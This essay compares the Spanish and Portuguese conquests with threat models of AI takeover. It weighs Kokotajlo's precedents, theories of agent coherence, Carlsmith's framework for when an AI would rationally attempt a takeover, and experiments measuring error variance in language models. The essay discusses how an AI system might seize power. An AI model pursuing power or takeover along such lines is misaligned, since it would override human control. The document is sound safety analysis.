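# Disanalogies between human conquerors and AI systems seeking power

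## The conquistador precedents and the argument built on them

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese expeditions brought down the Aztec and Inca empires and took several of the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean. Historians call their leaders conquistadors, the Spanish word for conquerors. Most of them began by commanding a few hundred Europeans, knew little about the countries they entered, and fought one another as well as the people they invaded.

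Some writers on AI treat the conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. They usually argue that if a few hundred men could seize an empire, an AI system might not need overwhelming power to do something comparable. One could also infer that an AI system might take power without being a perfectly coherent planner, since the conquerors quarrelled and improvised and still won. Coherence here includes having consistent preferences, pursuing one aim over a long time, and agreement between copies of the same system.

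Daniel Kokotajlo set out the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He wrote that he was not a historian and that the cases may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI. He took his narratives from Wikipedia, and several details need correcting.

### The three conquests

Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba early in 1519. Kokotajlo gives him about 500 men and 13 horses, a low count that covers only the start of the campaign. The chroniclers' counts, collected in Mexica Podcast's *Cortes Expedition Personnel*, are higher. Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's secretary and chaplain, reported 550 Spaniards, 50 sailors and 200 porters from Cuba. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, who served on the expedition, reported 508 men and about 100 sailors. Both reported 16 horses, and PBS's *The Fall of the Aztecs*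 gives the same number. In *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a review of a book by his colleague Matthew Restall, the historian Bernard Grunberg (2022) puts the party that left Cuba at almost 600 and the conquistadors of the whole war at about 2,100.

Cortés had no permission to conquer and sailed in defiance of Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Once ashore, he ran his ships aground so that his men could not leave. According to the timeline in the University of Idaho's *aztec empire in 1519*, he landed on 21 April 1519, entered the island capital of Tenochtitlan on 8 November and arrested its ruler, Moctezuma, six days later. He then governed through Moctezuma for some months.

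The governor, Velázquez, then sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. Velázquez himself stayed in Cuba, where smallpox had broken out, though Kokotajlo has him landing in person with twice Cortés's numbers. The sources put this second force at 600, 900 or 1,400 men, as María del Carmen Martínez Martínez notes in *La derrota de Narváez y la incorporación de sus hombres* (2020). Cortés marched to the coast, sent promises and gifts into Narváez's camp, attacked it at night in late May 1520, and made the defeated men swear to obey him. He then led them back to a capital in revolt. The Aztecs besieged the Spaniards in their quarters in the last week of June, and Moctezuma died there. (Kokotajlo and Restall both have the Spaniards murdering him; Grunberg thinks it likelier that he let himself die.) Hundreds of Spaniards were lost in the breakout on the night of 30 June. The survivors recovered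 in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with about a thousand Spaniards and a far larger native army. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 after an eleven-week siege.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 men, 62 of them mounted, when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in northern Peru on 16 November 1532. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war, and an epidemic had swept the empire. Pizarro promised peace, then ambushed the ruler's retinue and took him hostage. The Spaniards killed two thousand people or more. Horsemen and swordsmen must have done most of the killing, because the Spaniards had only a dozen harquebuses and four cannon, though Kokotajlo writes of a volley of gunfire. Atahualpa's subjects paid an enormous ransom, but the Spaniards executed him in July 1533. They then took Cuzco, the Inca capital, with the help of reinforcements and local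 allies, and installed Manco Inca as a puppet. Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco for ten months. By then Pizarro was falling out with his partner, Diego de Almagro, and the civil war between their followers led to both men's deaths. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

The third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, fits the pattern less well. He was an officer of the Portuguese crown, had more support from home than the two Spaniards, and wanted fortified ports rather than whole empires. His enemies had gunpowder, sometimes more of it than he did. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and that between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a royal plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean. But the size of his force varied more than that suggests. He attacked Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, with 460 men in 1507, and brought between 1,500 and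 1,700 Portuguese, plus local auxiliaries, to Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Aden in 1513. He also had not completed the plan by 1513. Aden, which commanded the entrance to the Red Sea, was one of its main objectives, and his assault there failed in March of that year. He had won Hormuz in 1507 but could not keep it, and the Portuguese did not regain it until 1515.

### An argument about strength

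In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo set out to refute what he called the simple model. In this model, an AI system first appears in a laboratory with little money and few resources. To take over, it must become stronger than the rest of the world combined, so it would need god-like intelligence or technology to make up the difference. Kokotajlo had heard versions of this view from other researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. One variant, which he later nicknamed "the China argument", is that China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI system would have to be vastly more capable than any human.

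Against this, he drew four lessons about how a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, and do it quickly. It can succeed even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only slightly better technology and cunning than its opponents, knows very little about the place it is invading, and is disunited.

On resources, Kokotajlo put Cortés's landing party at about a thousandth of the troops of Tenochtitlan. By his own figure of 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, it was nearer one in 160 to one in 600, which is still remarkable. To show that equipment was only part of the explanation, he imagined Cortés finding 500 local warriors, training them to use all his weapons, and going home. He doubted that those men would have taken Mexico, although they would have known the country far better. He guessed that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic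 skill that the invaders had acquired through practice elsewhere. As for information, Cortés set out on rumours of a rich empire. The evidence that the invaders were disunited is that Cortés fought Narváez, Pizarro's party fought Almagro's, and Albuquerque captured Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

These lessons share a different picture of how people seize power, which here means gaining control of a state or territory against the will of those who held it, by conquest, coup or deceit. In the talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The claimant never has to beat everyone at once. He offers people a ruler they expect others to accept too, defeats some rivals in battle, and uses each victory to gain new allies for the next fight.

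This works as a reply to the simple model, since one counterexample disproves a claim that something is necessary. But a narrower version of the model survives. By the final siege, Cortés's side had 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors on Kokotajlo's figures, so the winning coalition was roughly comparable in strength to its enemy. The conquests show that a coalition's leader can start without that strength, but not that a weak coalition can win.

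Kokotajlo added that if he was wrong about the conquerors' superior cunning, his conclusion would be stronger, because they would then have won with even less. That holds only if whatever else explains their success is also available to an AI system, which a lucky run or an epidemic that had already weakened the other side would not be. Readers pressed him on disease in particular, and for a time he attached the caveat "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. Reviewing the essay later, he stood by it and, to show why the question mattered, cited an estimate he thought was too low. In a report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had put the chance of a full takeover at only 40 per cent, even supposing that an AI system had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

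### The extension to coherence

The inference that takeover needs no coherent planner extends Kokotajlo's argument, which was not about whether a conqueror must plan consistently. The inference rests mainly on the lesson about disunity and partly on the lesson about poor information. If anything, Kokotajlo suggested that planning mattered, since he credited the conquistadors with "long-term plans that worked despite being breathtakingly ambitious".

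He asked why no local ruler had played the Spaniards off against each other, and answered, in part, that they "presumably were united in the ways that mattered". He expected AI systems to coordinate well too, and to be able to conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves. The Narváez affair suggests what this unity might have meant. Narváez's men had come for wealth and fame, Martínez Martínez writes, and Cortés won them over by talking of the riches inland. Cortés's veterans resented the jewels he gave to men they had just beaten, and Velázquez still had partisans in the ranks, but they all marched. The two parties disagreed about who should command and who should profit, but hardly at all about whether to take Mexico.

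Set out in steps, the extended argument is this:

- People of bounded rationality, who chose with limited knowledge and foresight and often worked against one another, have seized empires.
- AI systems that sought power would resemble those people in the respects that made their success possible.
- An AI takeover therefore does not require ideal rationality.

The historical claim that people have seized power without being ideally rational is true, but it does not need Cortés to establish it. No human being has ever been ideally rational, so every coup and conquest on record supports it. The conquistadors are interesting because they seem to have fallen far short of the ideal and still won against very long odds. But the conclusion is only that ideal rationality is not required. Cortés may have been far from ideally rational, but he held to one purpose for two years, through a rout that killed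 hundreds of his companions. The argument does not establish whether something much less persistent could do the same.

Historians disagree about how far short the conquerors fell. Matthew Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero. The Posthumous Faces of Hernando Cortés*, traces the standard story back to Cortés's own letters and to Gómara, who built on them. He observes that writers in that tradition credit Cortés even with the political divisions among the Mesoamericans. If the story of a master plan comes from Cortés himself, the real campaign may have involved much less planning. Restall later made that case at book length. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, a largely approving review, Cañizares-Esguerra says that Restall presents Cortés as a mediocrity and has the captains of the various Spanish factions making the key decisions. Grunberg disagrees, replying that the sources confirm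 that Cortés consulted his captains at critical moments but always made the final decision himself.

Restall's version supports the extended argument less than it seems to. It makes the Spaniards less coherent, but it does so by treating the fall of Tenochtitlan as a war among native powers with their own purposes, in which the Spaniards were one contingent. On that reading, a small, disorganised force did not seize an empire. The case is a useful precedent only if the Spaniards directed events, and Grunberg's account, in which one man had the last word, leaves room for more coherence at the top.

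Anyone comparing AI systems to conquistadors first has to decide what counts as one conqueror. A model is one trained AI system. An instance is one running copy of it, with its own task and memory, and a company can run a great many at once. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, and described the result as "basically 10 minds". If each model counts as one conqueror, the quarrel between Cortés and Narváez corresponds to a conflict between two models. It could instead correspond to a conflict between two instances of the same model. An agent can also be incoherent by pursuing one aim today and a different one tomorrow, but the historical cases provide no evidence about that.

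### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had cherry-picked three victories from a whole century. He replied that three men from one small corner of Europe had conquered in three separate regions within a few years of each other, and that dozens of lesser conquerors had followed them. He did not think coincidence could explain this. He also denied that the conquistadors had failed often and succeeded rarely, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and he found Albuquerque after twenty minutes of searching. This is some evidence for his view, but a search for successful conquerors would not turn up the failed ones.

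A questioner at the talk asked Kokotajlo about the failures. He answered that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same fate. Taken at face value, two successes and six to twelve failures give a success rate between one in seven and one in four. The count is very rough, and it mixes explorers with would-be conquerors, but it is enough to support his claim, which was only that such conquests are "occasionally possible".

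Some conquistadors who failed had the same advantages as those who succeeded. In 1520 Narváez had the governor's commission and, by most counts, a larger force than Cortés, but he lost his army in a night. He sailed for Florida in 1527 and died the following year, and four of his men came back. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, so he had seen how an empire could fall. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, roughly as many as Cortés had taken to Mexico, and spent three years crossing what is now the southern United States before he died of a fever. About half his men reached Mexico.

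Kokotajlo could fairly answer that neither man found an empire to conquer. Southern Chile is harder to dismiss, because the Spaniards there knew what they wanted, could draw on the wealth of Peru, and founded towns. The Mapuche killed the governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553, and in the years after 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of the mainland towns south of the Biobío river. They had no emperor or capital whose loss would have ended the war. Albuquerque's defeat at Aden also belongs on the list, because he is one of Kokotajlo's three conquerors and the defeat came in the middle of the campaign that made him an example.

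The failed expeditions make conquest by a small force look less likely, but still possible. They do more to weaken the inference that conquerors can succeed without being coherent. Testing that inference would require comparing the expeditions that won with those that lost. If both were equally disorderly, something else decided the outcome. If the losers quarrelled and improvised noticeably more, the winners were among the more coherent expeditions, and their success is poor evidence that coherence is unnecessary. Kokotajlo did not make this comparison, and his purpose did not require it. The failures described above do not settle the question. De Soto, for example, kept his expedition together for three years and gained nothing by it.

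Selection also operates before any fighting starts. Pinzón Ríos and Trejo Rivera (2019) list the Spanish voyages into the Gulf of Mexico, led by Francisco Hernández de Córdoba in 1517, Juan de Grijalva in 1518, and Cortés in 1519. The first two captains reached the same coasts and went back to Cuba, but Cortés chose to march inland.

### Attempt, execution and retention

That choice is one of three stages in a seizure of power. The attempt is the decision to try, execution is carrying it out, and retention is keeping what was won. Cortés passed from attempt to execution when he grounded his ships and marched on Tenochtitlan, and from execution to retention when the city fell. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Albuquerque took Hormuz in 1507 but failed to keep it, and he regained it only eight years later.

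The stages matter because the conquerors' disunity had different effects at different stages. Cortés could make his attempt only because he was willing to break with his own governor, since a perfectly united Spanish command would have stopped him. The clash with Narváez came during the execution stage and might have ended the enterprise if it had lasted longer than a night. The war between the followers of Pizarro and Almagro came mostly during the retention stage, after the Inca state had lost its ruler and its capital. By then, the Spaniards could survive a mistake that would have destroyed them at Cajamarca.

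Most differences between AI systems and sixteenth-century conquerors don't affect how much coherence a seizure of power needs. The conquerors wanted gold, land and titles, and an AI system might want something else entirely, but that changes the requirement only if the new aim takes longer to reach or is easier to lose sight of on the way. A difference counts for or against the analogy when it changes how much coherence some stage needs. For example, an AI system that did not need human cooperators, the people whose work, fighting or obedience a seizure depends on, would not have to keep its promises consistent to hold their trust, but it would also have nobody to carry on when it lost track of its plan.

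## What coherence means, and how much of it the conquerors had

Writers on AI use "coherence" for at least four properties. An agent has consistent preferences if its choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. It has long-horizon persistence if it holds to one aim through many steps and setbacks, and run-to-run consistency if it behaves the same way each time it gets the same task. A group of copies running at the same time has agreement between instances if the copies pursue the same end and do not work against each other.

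An agent can have one of these and lack the rest. A captain might besiege a city for ten years without settling what he wants from it. He would swap gold for a title, the title for land, and the land for gold. He is persistent, but his preferences are circular. A thermostat switches on at the same temperature every day, so it is almost perfectly consistent from run to run, but it has no aim to hold to. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein put the thermostat in the most coherent corner of a graph in his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, and a commenter objected that this treats simple stimulus and response as coherence. An army's soldiers might all serve the same king but forget each night what they did that day. They would agree completely and never fight each other, but they would have to plan the siege again every morning.

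Someone can also be highly coherent for only a short time. *Cohering and decohering* (MacIver, 2023) describes a person scrolling idly through Twitter who smells burning, turns off the gas, runs for the extinguisher and puts out the fire. For a minute or two everything in that person works towards one end, and then the unity is gone. That is long enough to deal with a kitchen fire, but the conquest of Mexico took two years and so required coherence that lasted much longer.

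Run-to-run consistency is different from having a goal, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits the errors of AI models into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which changes from run to run, and defines "incoherence" as variance's share of the error. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), points out that by this measure a model that hardly ever erred would count as very incoherent if its few errors were random, while a rock would count as extremely coherent. In the comments, a reader added that good players of many games vary their moves on purpose. A defender of the paper thought the rock was irrelevant because the question is about highly capable systems. One of the researchers conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a better name, and said that they had not studied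 whether errors within a single transcript are correlated.

### Consistent preferences and the money pump

The standard definition of consistent preferences comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. They considered choices between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

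- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided the other 70 per cent is the same in both cases.

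They proved that an agent that meets all four chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the captain with circular preferences has a chest of gold and 300 pesos, and will pay 10 pesos to swap what he has for something he prefers. He gives a trader the gold and 10 pesos for a title, then the title and 10 pesos for land, then the land and 10 pesos for the original gold. He now has the same gold but only 270 pesos. After ten rounds he has the gold and no money, even though he preferred each of the thirty trades to keeping what he had.

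Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI takeover, made a general argument from such cases in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some situation, give up things it wants and get nothing for them. Observers should expect to find less of this waste in more capable agents, so very capable AI systems should look like maximisers of expected utility. In *Counting-down vs counting-up coherence*, tsvibt (2022) explains that this would matter because such a mind would not defer to any other if it expected to become more competent than all of them.

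Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that the theorem rules out almost no behaviour. If utility can attach to whole histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. Showing that an expected-utility maximiser pursues goals in the ordinary sense requires an assumption about what its utility depends on, which the theorem does not supply.

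In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to a different step. The theorems usually cited derive a utility function from the axioms, but they do not prove that an agent who breaks an axiom must lose by it. Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose someone cannot rank a governorship against a fortune of 1,000 pesos, and still cannot when the fortune shrinks to 990. He might trade the 1,000 pesos for the governorship and then the governorship for the 990, and end up 10 pesos poorer. He can avoid this loss, and keep his incomplete preferences, by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already turned down.

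Shah and Thornley seem right about what the theorems prove. But Yudkowsky's point holds in a more modest form. Waste leaves an agent worse off, and the agent has reason to remove it when opponents can find and exploit it. A money pump requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences and can keep offering swaps, and no one in Mexico was in that position with Cortés. Moctezuma did try to exploit discord among the Spanish, and according to Díaz he secretly sent gold and provisions to Narváez. But that discord was a disagreement between two captains, and each man's own preferences could have been perfectly consistent.

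### Relative and absolute coherence

People who argue about whether cleverer agents are more coherent often have different comparisons in mind. In the 2026 discussion of the "Hot Mess" criticism, one commenter proposed separate names for them. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is how much the agent can put together at all. The commenter gave the example of Google, which has less relative coherence than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more. Four years earlier, tsvibt had made a similar distinction. "Counting-down" coherence, which the money pump argument is about, starts from an ideal agent and subtracts every waste and missed opportunity. "Counting-up" coherence starts from a rock and adds the abilities that a mind can combine.

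An agent can gain absolute coherence while losing relative coherence. A student who crams a textbook can solve more problems than before, but the new theorems are poorly connected to everything else the student knows. Another commenter applied this to conflict, saying that if A is more intelligent than B but less coherent, A may still be able to disempower B permanently, and may have better uses for its effort than making itself more coherent. The commenter suggested, without claiming to have evidence, that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses in coherence. An agent with unlimited aims would have more reason to increase its coherence first, as an investment.

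Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb for this trade-off, quoted in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, is that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this rule, an agent that has 100 units of capability and applies 30 per cent of them coherently has an effective capability of 30, which is more than that of a perfectly coherent agent with 20 units.

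The rule fits work in which effort adds up, such as digging a canal. It overestimates a disorderly agent when one mistake can ruin the whole project. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each of twenty stages has only about a 36 per cent chance of getting through them all, and extra strength helps only if it makes mistakes less likely or easier to survive.

The Spaniards in Mexico were low in relative coherence but high in absolute coherence. A better-run empire would have spared Cortés the fight with Narváez, which wasted some of what Spain could have brought to Mexico. With what remained, Cortés still had thirteen small warships built in Tlaxcala, carried in pieces across the mountains and launched on the lake around Tenochtitlan within a year of his expulsion from the city. The ships were ready in time for a siege in which tens of thousands of allied warriors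 took part.

### The conquerors' record

Cortés's improvisation and disobedience are weak evidence of inconsistent preferences. A man who changes his route after hearing of a new ally may still rank the possible outcomes as he did before. Cortés's defiance of Velázquez fits a stable preference for ruling Mexico himself over enriching his governor. Shah's argument also applies to the conquerors, since a few years of recorded choices fit many different rankings of outcomes. The conquests therefore offer no clear case of circular preferences, but they do not show that the conquerors' preferences were consistent either.

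Their persistence is much easier to see. Pizarro first sailed south from Panama in 1524 and had to turn back. On his second voyage he stayed on an island off the coast with about a dozen men after most of the others had gone home. He then crossed the Atlantic to obtain a royal licence, and met Atahualpa eight years after first setting out. Albuquerque took Goa early in 1510, lost it within months, and retook it in November. Kokotajlo describes Albuquerque's plan as conquering strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that no one else could trade there, and dates its completion to 1513. That is too early, since Albuquerque recovered Hormuz only in 1515, the year he died.

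Much of the conquerors' coherence came from ordinary human biology. Each of the three was one man with one memory, who woke each morning knowing what he wanted, what he had promised and who had betrayed him. He didn't need to be an exceptional planner to have this continuity.

We can learn almost nothing about run-to-run consistency from the histories, because each conquest happened once. Albuquerque came closest to a repeated trial when he attacked both Goa and Hormuz twice, but each time he returned with a larger force and knew the place better. Comparing captains doesn't help either. Grijalva turned back from the coast where Cortés marched inland, which is evidence that the two men differed, but not of how much either would have varied if he had faced the same situation again.

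The conquerors did worst on agreement, if each captain counts as an instance. There were the fights with Narváez and Almagro, and early in 1508 three of Albuquerque's captains deserted him at Hormuz, taking their ships to India while he was trying to hold the city. This disunity forced him to give up a city he had already taken, and he needed seven years to regain it.

The conquerors thus quarrelled a good deal but almost never lacked persistence. Another commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay was planning for AI systems about as messy as people, at least at first. Even if that is right, the conquistadors are a good guide only to systems that are messy in the same ways, quarrelsome but persistent.

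### Coherence for trying and coherence for succeeding

An agent may need less coherence to try to seize power than to succeed. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists what would have to be true for an AI system to attempt a takeover rationally, in three groups of prerequisites:

- Agency: the system can search through plans and carry one out, planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand, its later behaviour is coherent enough for the plan to survive, and the plans it considers include a takeover.
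- Goals: it cares about bringing about some outcome in the world, and looks far enough ahead for a takeover to be of use.
- Incentives: by its own standards, its best plan for takeover beats its best alternative.

The item about later behaviour, which Carlsmith calls "adequate execution coherence", is mainly a condition of success. Carlsmith's example of failure is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. The coherence only has to be adequate, so an agent can have enough of it while falling well short of the ideal.

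The incentives involve a weighing of risks. In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates it with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks her chance of getting away with it is roughly even, and success would mean going on the run under a new identity. Let *p* be her chance of success, *A* the value to her of the money in those circumstances, *I* her dislike of the lying and stealing involved, *F* how bad failure would be, and *S* how satisfied she is with her present life. One simple way to write the comparison is that she steals if

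*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *I*, 60 for *F* and 30 for *S*, an even chance of success gives 40 − 30 = 10, which is less than 30, so she stays honest. If her chance rises to 90 per cent, the result is 72 − 6 = 66, and she steals. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on takeover being very easy. If it is, failure hardly affects the calculation, and a system with many routes to power can probably find one that its inhibitions allow, so it need only value ruling slightly more than its best alternative. If takeover is hard, the other terms affect the decision more.

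The same comparison helps explain why Cortés went on where Grijalva had turned back. Both could plan, and both reached the same coast. But Cortés had sailed in defiance of his governor, so going home probably meant arrest, and a poor alternative can make a risky plan worth trying. After he ran his ships aground, his men could no longer sail home either. This made up for any lack of persistence, because those who might have changed their minds a month later had to stay.

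Deciding to march takes little persistence, but a rational agent that expected to drop the plan halfway would have a reason not to begin, because its chance of success would be low. An agent that misjudges itself might begin anyway. Carlsmith sets such cases aside by assuming that the attempt is rational and that the system's estimate of its own chances is fairly accurate. Would-be conquerors did not always meet that standard, and Narváez's last expedition, to Florida, looks like an example. Poor foresight could therefore lead to more attempts, each less likely to succeed.

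### Bostrom on advantages left unused

Some groups have had the chance to take great power and did not take it. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, would use it. His historical example, which he calls only "vaguely analogous", is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, wanted it to launch or threaten a first strike. In 1946 the American government proposed the milder Baruch Plan, under which it would have given up its monopoly and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan, and the United States did not impose a world government by force.

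Perhaps it could not have done so. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on the chapter led by Grace (2014), one participant noted that Russia had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities to atomic bombs might not have defeated it. Another participant replied that risk aversion would still matter. The United States would probably have refused a 50–50 gamble between ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI system without that aversion might accept it.

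Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back from seizing power. Extra resources may be worth less and less to it. It may settle for a result that is good enough, or refuse certain acts whatever their consequences. It may be unsure what would follow, or judge the drawbacks too great. Its members may also fear being shut out by each other. In a group of 100, 60 could seize power and shut out the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could shut out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could shut out the other 15. Any of the original 100 might therefore prefer to keep the existing rules. Bostrom adds that an AI system that was a single unified agent would not face this problem.

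Most of these reasons do not require incoherence. An agent can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms while valuing a second continent less than the first. It can also satisfy them while ranking every world in which it breaks a promise below every world in which it keeps it, as long as it weighs probabilities in the ordinary way and treats no difference as infinitely large. A perfectly consistent AI system with preferences like these might therefore leave an advantage unused.

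The fear of fellow conspirators does concern agreement, but its effect seems opposite to that of the breach between Cortés and Velázquez. Distrust holds Bostrom's hundred people back, whereas the breach let the conquest go ahead. The cases differ in how many people had to consent. A nuclear ultimatum would have needed the cooperation of much of the American state, and Grace remarked that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have found that hard to do. Cortés already had the ships and men he needed to begin. Disagreement can therefore block an attempt that needs everyone's consent and still leave a faction free to make its own attempt.

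Pizarro and Almagro's partnership broke down much as Bostrom's example suggests. The danger was clear enough beforehand, since the two had already quarrelled over titles and shares, but they still went ahead with the last voyage to Peru.

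## How consistent present AI agents are

The conquerors were persistent and quarrelsome. Present AI systems may combine the four properties differently, some of which researchers have measured. Most of the evidence is about whether a model fails in the same way when it repeats a task, and how long a task it can finish.

### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI models will fail. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might act so erratically that its failures serve no goal at all. To find variance's share of the error, they gave a fixed model the same question at least 30 times and used the formula

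error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The revised paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". This share is 0 when the model fails in the same way every time and approaches 1 when nearly all of its error comes from variance.

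For example, if a model fails a programming task's single pass-or-fail test with probability *f*, its error is *f*, its squared bias is *f*² and its variance is *f*(1 − *f*). Variance's share of the error is therefore 1 − *f*.

| Chance of failing | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
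| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 99.9% |

The experiments date from the summer of 2025. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Some tasks were multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Others came from SWE-bench, which requires an agent to fix a reported bug in real software. A third set covered safety-relevant behaviour, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

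In all these settings, variance's share of the error rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Part of this could reflect difficulty, since models reason for longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. This comparison is better evidence, but it does not prove that long reasoning causes the scatter, since the reasoning may have gone wrong first and made the run longer.

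One commenter thought the finding trivial, because harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason for consistent misbehaviour to increase with difficulty. The table suggests otherwise, at least for pass-or-fail scoring. When a model fails a single question more often, variance makes up a smaller share of its error. If that share rises while the model does worse, its failures must be spreading across many questions instead of concentrating on a few that it always gets wrong.

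Letting models reason for longer slightly reduced variance's share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias did not change. A model that fails one time in ten has nine times as much variance as squared bias, so averaging nine of its answers would cut variance's share from 90 per cent to half. But Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo what it has done and try again. Nor could Cortés have undone his attack on Narváez's camp and tried again. An AI system could still compare many drafts of a plan before acting on one.

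### Larger models and an artificial optimiser

The results on model size are mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), larger models did better on every group of general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. The critical post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that even Gemma's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five question groups.

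Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial case in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that walks downhill step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional valley,

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*),

where *b* is the lowest point and the matrix *A* makes some sides much steeper than others. They generated 20,000 example walks of 4,096 steps and trained the networks on most of them. Then they let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to hold a long course towards it.

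The critic replied that the smaller networks missed the bottom because they were unable to reach it, not because they had a different goal. That seems right, since nothing in the training gave them one. The scatter in the results came from the different starting points, since each network always produced its most probable output and would have repeated any given walk exactly. The experiment is closer to a test of long-horizon persistence than of run-to-run consistency.

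Sohl-Dickstein, the project's senior researcher, answered that greater intelligence was robustly linked to more incoherent errors in two of the three settings. One was the artificial optimiser. The other was a survey from his 2023 essay, in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey recorded opinions about whether each entity seemed to pursue a single goal, not the variance in its errors. The evidence from actual language models better supports his more cautious summary that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on a fixed task less incoherent.

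### A model that almost never errs

The critic's example of a model that rarely errs had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. If 0.000001 is the squared bias, the total error is 0.001001, and variance makes up 99.9 per cent of it. This nearly matches the last row of the table, a model that fails at random one time in a thousand. The critic asked why anyone should find that reassuring.

Sohl-Dickstein thought we would be much better off with inconsistent models. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between instances and change over time. He also said that the measure doesn't cover how often a model errs or how consistent its successful runs are.

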